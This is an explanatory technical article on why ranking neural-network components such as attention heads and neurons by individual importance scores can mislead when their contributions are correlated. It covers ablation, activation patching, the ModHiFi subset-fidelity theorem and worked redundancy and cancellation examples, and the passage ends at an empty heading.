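# Why ranking neural-network components by individual importance can mislead when their contributions are correlated

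## What does it mean to rank a network's components by importance?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Researchers often begin by asking which parts matter for a given behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. They usually answer by scoring the importance of every component and keeping the highest-scoring ones. A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off or replace separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a channel in an image network, or an edge (the connection that carries one part's output to another).

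### Components and their contributions

Most work on ranking concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

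The same holds inside an attention block, though the usual description hides it. That description stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product turns into a sum with one term per head. Feed-forward layers decompose too. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, a paper on pruning and editing trained networks, write the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons, each term being a neuron's activation times its outgoing weights, and the output of a convolutional layer as a sum over input channels. The general form is

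y = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where y is the layer's output (or the residual stream) and aᵢ is the *contribution* of component i.

This sum is exact for any single run of the network, but it does not predict the effect of removing a term. Later layers read the residual stream, so removing an early head also changes what later heads add. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it (layer normalisation), so the effect of one contribution depends on the size of the total. Neither complication arises within a single linear layer, the setting in which Kashyap and colleagues prove that keeping the top scorers gives the best set, provided the contributions are uncorrelated. They leave attention to future work, so applying their result to attention heads is an inference.

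### A standard test case

Many of the experiments use GPT-2 small and one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary".

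Wang and colleagues measure success by the *logit difference*. A logit is the score that the model assigns to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, and it gives the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

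The logit difference suits a sum of contributions because each vector added to the residual stream adds some amount to it, layer normalisation aside, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Probabilities don't add in this way. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Researchers still choose IOI for other practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) cites the single-token answer, which makes scoring easy, and the templates, which vary names, places and objects in a controlled way.

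### Switching a component off

Researchers *ablate* a component to find out what it does for a behaviour. They replace its contribution with something uninformative and see how the output changes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random.

The choice of replacement value can change the ranking, even for the same components of the same model on the same task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average value as a constant. They settled on mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the average keeps the grammar and loses the answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that an ablation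 deletes information, which is the effect one wants to measure, but that the replacement value can also cause the rest of the network to treat the input as a different one. On IOI, Li and Janson scored heads and MLP blocks by several methods and compared each ranking with the one they got from swapping in values from a matched sentence with other names. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

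*Activation patching* replaces a component's value with its value from a matched prompt. It needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, in which some key fact differs. *Noising* puts a component's corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* puts its clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the behaviour returns. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, recommends noising for finding which components must stay intact and denoising for finding which can flip the result alone. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not mirror images.

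Patching costs one run of the model per component. That is nothing for 144 heads, but it becomes expensive for edges or neurons, which are far more numerous. *Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus:

score = (corrupted value − clean value) · (gradient of the metric at the clean value)

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as the component's value changes, so multiplying it by the full change in that value estimates the effect on the metric. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the network.

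The estimate can be poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between attribution scores and true patching effects (R² of 0.27), although their method still recovered known circuits better overall than the slower technique they tested it against. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tested how well attribution patching ranks attention heads. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between two rankings, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across models and tasks. At 0.35, the method orders about two-thirds of head pairs correctly. On IOI, it recovered 95% of the 20 heads that true patching ranked highest. It ranked one head 27th that true patching ranked seventh, so keeping only the top 20 would discard that head.

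### From scores to a circuit

A *circuit* is a subset of components proposed to carry out a given behaviour. The standard check is *faithfulness*, which measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI. With the other heads ablated, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Many later papers, including *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025), report faithfulness as the ratio of the circuit's score to the full model's.

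Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. The more common automated route is shorter:

1. Score every component singly, by ablation, patching or attribution patching. Any such score is a *singleton score*.
2. Sort the components by score.
3. Keep the k components at the top. This is *top-k selection*.
4. Ablate the rest and measure faithfulness. If it is too low, raise k.

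Syed and colleagues do this with edges. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, build it into their definition of the problem, in which a discovery method scores each unit and the circuit at any budget K is the first K units in the ranking. Their check reverses step 4. They corrupt the chosen units, leave the others clean, and measure how quickly the behaviour degrades as K grows.

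Researchers now use this procedure well beyond GPT-2. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how protein language models detect repeated sequences. It averages attribution scores over 500 pairs of inputs and ranks heads and MLPs by absolute score. It then builds circuits of 100, 200, 300 components and so on, and searches between those sizes for a circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) zeroes each of the sixteen heads in a particle-physics classifier, ranks them by the drop in logit difference, and takes the top six as candidates for further tests. The same six heads ranked highest in all five training runs, though their order varied. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can still be a poor guide to how much a set of components matters together.

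### What a singleton score measures

A singleton score depends on the state of the other components during the test. A *leave-one-out score* measures how much is lost when one component is removed and the rest stay. Noising and the zero ablation in the particle-physics study both give leave-one-out scores. A *keep-one score* measures how much of the output one component can reproduce alone. Kashyap and colleagues use a keep-one score, the share of a layer's output that a single contribution can reconstruct after the best possible rescaling.

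If contributions stay fixed and the metric is linear in their sum, a component gets the same score whether we measure the effect of adding it or removing it. A head that contributes 2 units of logit difference raises the total by 2 when added and lowers it by 2 when removed. When components depend on one another, the two scores can contradict each other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that switches on if either A or B is on. Restoring A alone brings back the behaviour, so denoising gives A a high score. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still switches C on, so noising gives A a score of zero. Backup heads, which take over when the usual heads are removed, produce this pattern in real models. If C needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour and restoring A alone has no effect, so the scores are reversed.

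However, denoising only approximates a keep-one test, because a late component's clean value already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. Patching in that value alone can restore the behaviour, even when patching an essential earlier component alone appears to do nothing.

A ranking also depends on whether it counts the sign of a component's effect. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head), that push against the right answer on IOI, so removing them raises the logit difference. A signed ranking puts these heads at the bottom, while an absolute ranking puts them near the top. Which ranking is right depends on what the circuit is for. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe a benchmark that ranks by signed score when the goal is high performance on the task and by absolute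 score when the goal is to match the full model, including its faults. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may look like a complete account of the behaviour.

The signs of edge scores can also complicate a ranking. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed edge scores for GPT-2 on IOI over ten samples of the data, and 9.1% of the edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Haklay and colleagues show that an edge with a large positive effect at one position in the sentence and a large negative effect at another can have a total near zero. Taking absolute values before summing over positions, instead of after, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges on IOI, compared with 3.9% when one method was repeated on different subsets of the data.

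### Where the logic jumps

Researchers rank components individually because testing every combination would take too long. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 767 trillion different subsets of size 10. Testing them all at a thousand subsets a second would take about 24,000 years, whereas scoring each head individually takes 144 tests. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write that scoring N components takes on the order of N runs, while searching all their combinations takes on the order of 2ᴺ. They add that top-k and greedy shortcuts are not guaranteed to find the best set.

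Step 3 extrapolates from the scores to a network state that no scoring experiment produced. A leave-one-out score is measured with 143 heads working, and a keep-one score with only one. The claim about a circuit of ten heads concerns a network with ten working and 134 ablated.

The faithfulness test in step 4 does produce that state, and it will expose a set that fails badly. But a pass shows only that this set is good enough, not that no other ten heads would do better or that the model depends on these ten. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises patching papers in general for calling a set of components *the* mechanism after showing that intervening on it changes a behaviour, when other sets might serve equally well.

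Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on IOI when they knocked out any single MLP block after the first. When they knocked out all eleven of these blocks together, the model could no longer do the task. A leave-one-out ranking would have put these blocks near the bottom, even though the model needs them as a group to do the task.

A subtler sign of the same gap appears in the work of Nikankin and colleagues, who replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. In early experiments the totals rose significantly, but faithfulness did not improve to match. They suspect the cause is error in the scores, which only estimate each edge's true importance. That may well be part of the cause, since attribution patching tracks real patching only loosely. But adding up even perfect scores assumes that a set's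 effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects, and the MLP result shows that this assumption can fail badly.

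## When does keeping the top k components give the best set?

Kashyap and colleagues analyse a single linear layer whose components make uncorrelated contributions. In this case, a set's effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects. The researchers wanted to shrink trained networks, or make them forget a class of images, without the original training data or loss function, so they needed a measure of importance that depends only on the layer's output.

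### Subset fidelity

Their measure is *subset fidelity*, the share of a layer's output that a set of components can reproduce after the best possible rescaling. Take the layer's output y = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ, keep the components in a set S, multiply each kept contribution aᵢ by a number δᵢ, and discard the rest. The fidelity of S is

F(S) = 1 − (smallest possible E‖y − Σ δᵢaᵢ‖²) / E‖y‖²

where the sum runs over the components in S, E is the average over inputs, and ‖·‖² is squared length. The average squared length of a vector is its *energy*. The multipliers δᵢ are the *compensation*, because they let the kept components make up for the missing ones.

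Fidelity lies between 0 and 1. It cannot be negative, because setting every multiplier to zero gives a fidelity of zero. Adding a component never lowers fidelity, because its multiplier can be set to zero.

The rest of the theory uses only the *similarity matrix* Q, whose entry qᵢⱼ is the expected inner product of contributions i and j. The diagonal entry qᵢᵢ is the energy of contribution i. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two contributions tend to point the same way on the same inputs, and negative when they tend to cancel. The entries sum to the energy of y. Removing a set of components without compensation causes an error equal to the sum of the entries whose row and column are both in that set.

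With compensation, the kept components can absorb some of that error. Minimising the error gives the multipliers

δ = 1 + K⁻¹B1

where K is the block of Q among the kept components, B is the block between kept and removed components, and 1 is a vector of ones. The first term leaves each kept component as it was. The second adds whatever part of the removed sum the kept components can predict. If a₂ is an exact copy of a₁ and the researcher removes a₂, the formula doubles a₁ and nothing is lost.

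For a single component, the best multiplier is αᵢ = (Σⱼ qᵢⱼ) / qᵢᵢ. Substituting it into the definition gives the singleton fidelity

sᵢ = (Σⱼ qᵢⱼ)² / (qᵢᵢ · sum of all entries of Q)

This keep-one score also depends on the other components. Its numerator is the squared sum of row i of Q, so a component scores higher when other components' contributions resemble its own.

### The theorem and its proof

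Suppose now that the contributions are uncorrelated, so every off-diagonal entry of Q is zero. The block B is then zero and every multiplier equals 1. Kept components can't make up for removed ones because they share nothing with them. The error is just the energy of the removed components, which leaves

F(S) = (sum of qᵢᵢ over the kept components) / (sum of all qᵢᵢ)

The singleton formula reduces in the same way to sᵢ = qᵢᵢ / (sum of all qᵢᵢ). A set's fidelity is therefore the sum of its members' singleton fidelities, so the best set of size k contains the k components with the highest singleton fidelities. Kashyap and colleagues assume that there are no ties. If there are, several sets can be equally good.

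If five uncorrelated neurons have energies 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, their singleton fidelities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The best pair is the first two, with fidelity 0.70, and replacing the second neuron with the third lowers it to 0.55. The best three are the first three, with fidelity 0.85. Removing only the first neuron lowers fidelity by 0.40, which equals its singleton fidelity, so keep-one and leave-one-out scores agree. The fewest neurons needed to reach a given fidelity can also be found by adding neurons in ranked order until the total is high enough.

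None of this holds for a general Q, and finding the best set is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But top-k selection does not collapse at the first sign of correlation. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, studied the equivalent problem in statistics, choosing k variables that together best predict another variable. They analysed a method they call Oblivious, which takes the k variables that individually correlate most with the target and disregards how the variables correlate with one another. The method always achieves at least this fraction of the best set's score:

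λ_min / λ_max

Here Q is rescaled to have ones on its diagonal, and the two λs are the smallest and largest eigenvalues across all k-by-k blocks of Q. When contributions are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the fraction is 1, so the 2025 theorem is a special case of the 2011 bound.

The bound weakens quickly as correlation increases. For k = 2, if the strongest correlation between any two contributions is 0.1, top-k selection achieves at least 82% of the best fidelity. At a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee is only 33%. Small correlations also add up across components. With k = 10 and every pair correlated at 0.1, the guarantee is 47%. These are lower bounds, so top-k selection may perform much better.

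### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the output is a sum of contributions that stay fixed when others are removed. Neurons feeding the same linear layer and heads in the same attention block meet this condition because they work in parallel. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats removing a head as deleting one block of rows from the attention output matrix, and measures the damage with the same squared error it uses for feed-forward channels. The theorem's algebra should therefore also apply to the heads of a single block, but not to a circuit that spans several layers, where contributions do not stay fixed.

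Using squared error matters too, because the energies of uncorrelated vectors add and most other measures of error do not. For example, one contribution to a number might be +1 or −1 with equal probability, while a second, independent contribution is zero 98% of the time and otherwise +10 or −10. Their energies are 1 and 2, so keeping the second gives the lower squared error. But dropping the first gives an average absolute error of 1, and dropping the second gives only 0.2, so keeping the first gives the lower absolute error.

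To the extent that components' contributions add up to the logit difference used on the IOI task, their averages also add up, whether or not the contributions are correlated. Keeping the k components with the highest signed average contributions would therefore give the highest average logit difference for every k. Correlation matters when the aim is to match the full model's output on each input, because the errors from removing two components can then reinforce or cancel each other.

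The theorem also limits the number of components, not their total size. One MLP block in GPT-2 small has about 24 times as many weights as one attention head, so a ranking that mixes the two ignores a large difference in size. Suppose the chosen components can have a total size of at most 10. A component with energy 8 and size 10 ranks above two others with energies 6 and 5 and size 5 each, but the two smaller ones fit together and have a total energy of 11. When sizes differ, choosing the best set is a knapsack problem even if the components are uncorrelated, and ranking by score alone no longer solves it.

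Kashyap and colleagues prove the theorem for one output channel at a time. A neuron usually feeds many output channels and may rank first for one and last for another. If every channel's Q is diagonal, ranking neurons by their total energy across channels still gives the best set for the layer's total squared error. The pruning method for image networks instead keeps every input channel that appears in the top set of any output channel. The number kept therefore isn't fixed in advance, and the theorem no longer guarantees that these channels form the best set of their size. El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, had already posed the problem for all output channels at once, choosing one set of neurons together with their new outgoing weights.

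### What "uncorrelated" means here

In statistics, two quantities are uncorrelated if their deviations from their averages have an expected product of zero. The theorem's condition uses the contributions themselves, without subtracting their averages. Two independent contributions that each average 3 are uncorrelated, but their off-diagonal entry in Q is their expected product, 9.

This makes the condition hard to meet in some common networks. In a feed-forward layer, the entry for neurons i and j at one output coordinate is the product of their outgoing weights to that coordinate, multiplied by the expected product of their activations. ReLU activations are never negative, because the function turns negative values into zero. Two ReLU neurons with non-zero weights to the same coordinate are therefore uncorrelated only if they are never active on the same token.

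The condition is easier to meet when the contributions are whole vectors, such as the outputs attention heads write to the residual stream. If two heads always write in perpendicular directions, their contributions have an inner product of zero even when both heads are active on the same inputs.

The right version of Q depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation removes the whole contribution, including its average, so the uncentred Q applies. Mean ablation removes only the deviation from the average, so the error depends on the ordinary covariance matrix. For resample ablation, the error depends on twice this matrix if all the replacement values come from one other random input. Kashyap and colleagues subtract stored averages in image networks that use batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel.

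Choosing between zero and mean ablation can reverse a ranking even when Q is diagonal under both. Suppose one component's contribution has mean 10 and variance 0.1, and another's is independent of it, with mean 0 and variance 4. Their energies are 100.1 and 4 under zero ablation, but 0.1 and 4 under mean ablation. If only one component can be kept, the best choice is therefore the first under zero ablation and the second under mean ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that later parts of GPT-2 small use some components' averages as constants, and such components would resemble the first one here.

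### Ranking can work when contributions are correlated

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, but not a necessary one. Suppose that

Q = D + c11ᵀ

where D is diagonal with entries dᵢ, and the second term adds the same number c to every entry of the matrix. This happens when every component carries one shared signal plus an uncorrelated part of its own. If a researcher removes m components without compensation, the error is

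(sum of dᵢ over the removed components) + cm²

The second term is the same for every set of size m, so the best choice is to remove the components with the smallest dᵢ. Since qᵢᵢ = dᵢ + c, these are also the components with the least energy.

With four components, d = (4, 3, 2, 1) and c = 5, the energies are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and every pair has a correlation between 0.59 and 0.77. Removing the two components with the lowest energy leaves an error of 23. Removing any other pair leaves a larger error, up to 27 for the two with the highest energy. Ranking by energy therefore finds the best set, even though the theorem's condition fails for every pair.

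The result depends on which score is used for ranking. The same four components have singleton fidelities of 0.71, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.82, which reverses their order by energy, because the component with the least signal of its own is the purest copy of the shared signal. Keeping the top two by fidelity therefore keeps the worst pair. It is still the worst pair after optimal compensation, but the difference is then small, with a fidelity of 0.896 against 0.914 for the best pair.

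### From one layer to the whole network

A perfect choice for one layer is useful only if the layer's error says something about the network's final output. Kashyap and colleagues link the two with a second theorem. If a researcher removes components from layer l, then

E‖change in final output‖² ≤ C² · (squared error at layer l)

where the layer's error is the sum over output channels of the relevant entries of Q, and C depends on the later layers. The proof treats each later layer as a function that can magnify a change in its input by at most some fixed factor, then multiplies the factors together. Normalisation layers need special treatment. They divide by the length of a vector, so they can magnify a change without limit when that length is near zero. The researchers measured the lengths on 100 text samples in several trained models and found minimum values between 0.2 and 60, which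 keeps the factor finite in practice.

Multiplying worst cases produces enormous constants, so the resulting bound rules out almost nothing. For ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the constants run to 38 orders of magnitude. When the researchers removed random sets of weights and compared the two errors directly, the final error was only about 10 to 50 times the local one.

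Those measured ratios are more encouraging, but they come from random removals, whereas a pruning method selects what it removes. A tight upper bound wouldn't preserve rankings either. If one set's error grew tenfold and another's fiftyfold, the first could start with three times the local error and still produce less error at the output. Kashyap and colleagues never compute the constants in their algorithm, and they describe the bound as a motivating principle.

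### What the experiments tested

The researchers first tested whether small sets of high fidelity exist. For each set size, they drew 1,000 random subsets of a layer's components and recorded the highest fidelity. For OPT-125M, a small language model, they drew only 100 because of the computation required. In at least half of the layers, some set with no more than 20% of the components reached a fidelity of around 0.8. Fewer layers had such sets when the network was trained on a harder task.

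The search never used singleton scores, so it does not test ranking. Its result could also come from either an uncorrelated or a correlated layer. In an uncorrelated layer, a random fifth of the components has an average fidelity of 0.2, so reaching 0.8 requires a few components to hold most of the energy. In a correlated layer, the energy can be spread widely, because a few rescaled components can stand in for many similar ones. The theorem's conditions hold in the first case but not in the second.

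The removal experiment tests the scores more directly. The researchers removed about 22% of the channels from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy fell by about 70 percentage points when they removed high-fidelity channels, 32 when they removed random channels, and about 1 when they removed low-fidelity channels. Similarly, slight noise in 20% of the high-fidelity components lowered accuracy by around 12 points, while the same noise in 80% of the others lowered it by 1.

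These large differences show that the score separates important channels from unimportant ones. But the top-ranked set was compared only with random sets and sets chosen to be bad, so we can't conclude that it is the best set of its size.

The researchers pruned the feed-forward neurons of the language model Llama-2-7B without retraining. They compared their method with SliceGPT, which narrows the vectors passing through the network, and ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers. The table gives average accuracy on five standard question sets, on which the unpruned model scores 69.00.

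| Sparsity | ModHiFi, scored on Alpaca | ModHiFi, scored on WikiText-2 | SliceGPT | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.96 | 64.23 | 59.96 | – |
| 20% | 60.62 | 57.16 | 51.39 | 59.95 |
| 30% | 52.44 | 48.63 | 45.82 | 53.25 |

ModHiFi does best at moderate sparsity and falls slightly behind ShortGPT at 30%. Computing the scores on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead of WikiText-2 adds between 1.7 and 3.8 points, which is almost as large as some of the differences between methods. Because the three methods remove different kinds of parts, the comparison can't separate the benefit of ranking neurons this way from the benefit of pruning neurons rather than other parts.

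The ImageNet results are even harder to attribute to the ranking. The pruned ResNet-50 kept 73.82% accuracy with 3.66 times less computation, slightly better than its closest rival, but the researchers trained it for another 160 epochs (passes through the data) after pruning. That much training can make up for a mediocre choice of channels.

The unlearning experiments disabled the components with the highest fidelity on one class of images instead of keeping them. In ResNet-50, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94.99% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 92.98%. In a Swin Transformer, which applies attention to images, accuracy on the other classes fell from 92.31% to 73.57%. A component's score on one class measures its importance to that class but not to the others.

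### Which score did the ranking use?

The theorem concerns singleton fidelity, but the code for these experiments ranks components by approximations to it. For image networks, the appendix gives the score as the row sum Σⱼ qᵢⱼ, the expected inner product between a component's contribution and the full output. Fidelity is the square of that sum divided by the component's own energy, so the two scores can rank components differently. A component with row sum 4 and energy 4 ranks above one with row sum 3 and energy 1 by row sum, but below it by fidelity (4 versus 9).

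The main text instead describes the multiplier αᵢ as revealing high-fidelity components. That can't be right in the theorem's setting, where αᵢ equals 1 for every component and so can't be used to rank them.

For language models, Kashyap and colleagues factor Q into a triangular matrix L times its transpose (the Cholesky decomposition) and score component i by the squared length of row i of L. They present this score as an estimate of fidelity, but it equals the diagonal entry qᵢᵢ. They also add a small constant to the diagonal for numerical stability, which raises every score equally and doesn't change the order. The Llama-2 ranking therefore orders components by energy, and the off-diagonal entries of Q don't affect it.

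A neuron's energy at one output coordinate is its squared outgoing weight times its mean squared activation. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* describes independent scores of this general kind, built from weight size and activation energy, as typical of existing pruning methods. So the Llama-2 results are evidence for a fairly conventional score.

If Q is diagonal, ranking components by fidelity, row sum or energy gives the same order, and the theorem supports all three. When contributions are correlated, the three measures can each give a different order, and good results with one don't show that the others work.

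### Do good results rescue the assumption?

Kashyap and colleagues concede that contributions are rarely exactly uncorrelated. They argue that the theorem is still a sound justification for ranking, and cite their experiments as proof that ranking works in practice. The experiments support using the ranking for pruning, where the aim is a smaller network that performs well. They give much less support for calling the top k components the best set, because none compares that set with one chosen jointly and given the same compensation.

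El Halabi and colleagues made such a comparison using different individual scores. They pruned three small image classifiers without retraining, using 512 training images, and reweighted the remaining connections in the same way for every method. On LeNet, a network for reading handwritten digits, joint selection consistently beat individual scores. On ResNet56 and VGG11, two simple individual scores, the size of a channel's outgoing weights and its activation times its gradient, nearly matched the best joint methods at most levels of compression. Joint selection was clearly better on ResNet56 only under very heavy compression. A good pruning result is therefore weak evidence that the ranking found the best set, since quite different sets can reach similar accuracy once the remaining weights are adjusted.

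The benefit of that adjustment is evidence against the assumption. If contributions were uncorrelated, the best multipliers would all equal 1 and compensation would change nothing. When Kashyap and colleagues added compensation to their pruning of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with batch-normalisation statistics already corrected, accuracy rose from 93.17% to 93.76% while the reduction in computation grew from 2.53-fold to 3.22-fold. El Halabi and colleagues also found that reweighting significantly improved nearly every method they tried. Kept components can make up for removed ones only if their contributions overlap, so the off-diagonal entries of Q in these networks must be large enough to matter. Kashyap and colleagues do not report how large they are, although their method estimates Q to compute the compensation.

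## What goes wrong when contributions are correlated?

When contributions are correlated, top-k selection can fill a set with copies of one signal or discard a component that the output depends on. The examples below show both failures in layers small enough to work out by hand. In them, u, v and w are vectors that vary from input to input. Each has energy 1, and they are orthogonal, so the expected inner product of any two is zero.

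### Redundancy

Suppose a layer has four components with these contributions:

a₁ = u, a₂ = u, a₃ = 1.5v, a₄ = 0.5w

The output is 2u + 1.5v + 0.5w, and its energy is 4 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 6.5. The only correlated pair is a₁ and a₂, with q₁₂ = 1.

Doubling either copy of u reproduces all of 2u, so each copy has a keep-one score of 4/6.5 = 0.615. The scores of a₃ and a₄ are 0.346 and 0.038, so the two copies rank highest. But keeping both still gives a fidelity of 0.615, because the second copy adds nothing once the first is doubled. Replacing either copy with a₃ raises the fidelity to 0.96, the best possible for two components.

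Leave-one-out scoring with compensation causes the opposite mistake. If a researcher removes one copy, the other doubles and the layer loses nothing, so both copies score zero. a₃ and a₄ again score 0.346 and 0.038, so top-k selection keeps them and removes both copies, even though each copy is dispensable only while the other remains. Neither a₃ nor a₄ contains any u, and their joint fidelity is 0.385, the lowest of any pair.

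The keep-one result occurs because the score ignores the scale of any component. If we cut a component into ten identical slices, each slice is the original divided by ten, so each gets the original's full score and one signal can fill a top-ten list. Leave-one-out scoring with compensation gives every slice a score of zero, so neither score measures how much of the signal a slice supplies.

### Cancellation

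Now suppose a layer has three components:

a₁ = v + 3u, a₂ = −3u, a₃ = 0.5w

The two u terms cancel, so the output is v + 0.5w and its energy is 1.25. The contributions have energies 10, 9 and 0.25, and q₁₂ = −9.

Most of a₁ is u, which the output lacks, so the best multiplier for a₁ alone is only 0.1 and its keep-one score is 0.08. The score of a₂ is 0, because no multiple of u helps to reproduce v + 0.5w. The highest score is 0.2, for a₃. Keeping the two highest-scoring components, a₃ and a₁, gives a joint fidelity of 0.28. The best pair is a₁ and a₂, with a joint fidelity of 0.8, even though a₂ scored 0 and a₃ ranked first.

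Leave-one-out scores do better here. With compensation, the scores for a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0.8, 0.72 and 0.2, so a₁ and a₂ rank highest. But a researcher who can keep only one component would use this ranking to choose a₁, which gives a fidelity of 0.08, while a₃ would give 0.2.

A better score can't fix this, because the best pair doesn't contain the best single component, a₃. A ranking's top two always include its top one, so no ranking of these three components can put both the best single component and the best pair at the top. Any method that adds components one at a time and never drops one has the same limitation.

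### The same examples without compensation

Circuit experiments usually ablate the components outside the circuit and leave the rest unchanged, which fixes the multiplier of every remaining component at 1. We can still measure success as 1 − (error / output energy), but this can now be negative, because a badly chosen set can have a larger error than an output of zero. The table shows the pair each score selects and how well that pair does.

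| Example | Method | With compensation | Without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Keep-one | a₁, a₂: 0.615 | a₁, a₂: 0.615 |
| Redundancy | Leave-one-out | a₃, a₄: 0.385 | a₁ or a₂, a₃: 0.808 |
| Redundancy | Best pair | a₁ or a₂, a₃: 0.962 | a₁ or a₂, a₃: 0.808 |
| Cancellation | Keep-one | a₁, a₃: 0.28 | a₁, a₃: −6.2 |
| Cancellation | Leave-one-out | a₁, a₂: 0.8 | a₁, a₂: 0.8 |
| Cancellation | Best pair | a₁, a₂: 0.8 | a₁, a₂: 0.8 |

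Both keep-one failures remain. The redundancy failure becomes milder because one copy of u supplies only half of 2u, so the second copy is now useful. The cancellation failure becomes far worse. Keeping a₁ without a₂ leaves 3u in the output, an error of 9. Removing all three components would do less damage, since the layer's entire output has an energy of 1.25.

Without compensation, the leave-one-out failure disappears, but only because of the numbers in this example. A component's leave-one-out score is then proportional to its energy, and the four energies are 1, 1, 2.25 and 0.25. If a₄ is changed from 0.5w to 1.2w, its energy becomes 1.44. The ranking then keeps a₃ and a₄ and removes both copies of u, which is again the worst pair to remove. The resulting error is 4, compared with 2.44 for removing one copy and a₄.

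### What it costs to remove several components

These results follow from a short formula. If a researcher removes a set of components without compensation, the error is the energy of the sum of their contributions. Multiplying out that squared sum gives each contribution's inner product with itself once and its inner product with each other removed contribution twice:

error = (sum of qᵢᵢ over removed components) + 2 × (sum of qᵢⱼ over removed pairs)

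Adding up leave-one-out scores gives only the first term. A positive off-diagonal entry makes joint removal do more damage than the sum of the separate removals, as with the two copies of u, where the total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A negative entry makes it do less. In the cancellation example, removing both a₁ and a₂ does damage of 10 + 9 − 18 = 1, although removing either one alone does at least 9. Ranking by energy can therefore remove a whole group of similar components too readily, or keep a large cancelling pair that the layer could lose with little damage. Kashyap and colleagues describe Q as a graph with the off-diagonal entries as weighted links, so finding the best set resembles finding a tightly linked group whose joint removal does the most damage.

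The second term can dominate even when every correlation is weak, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of components. For example, if 100 components each have energy 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the effects of removing each component separately add up to 100, but removing all of them together has an effect of 1,090. If every pair instead had a correlation of −1/99, about −0.01, the contributions would cancel completely and removing them all would have no effect.

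Researchers who prune individual weights face the same problem. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that much better pruning depends on the combined effect of removing several weights, and its subtitle refers to weights that "cancel one another". *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) points out that removing weights one at a time implicitly treats them as independent, and that a method that considers them together may remove more by balancing their effects. Both papers estimate changes in the network's loss rather than in one layer's output, so they support the general idea but not the exact formula above.

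Compensation subtracts a further term from the error:

error = (sum of all entries of Q among removed components) − bᵀK⁻¹b

As before, K is the block of Q among the kept components. For each kept component, b contains the sum of its entries in Q with all the removed components. The subtracted term is never negative, whatever the signs in b, because each multiplier can be raised or lowered as needed. In the redundancy example, the error from removing a₂ and a₄ is 1.25 without compensation. Doubling a₁ reduces it to 0.25.

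### How much correlation does it take?

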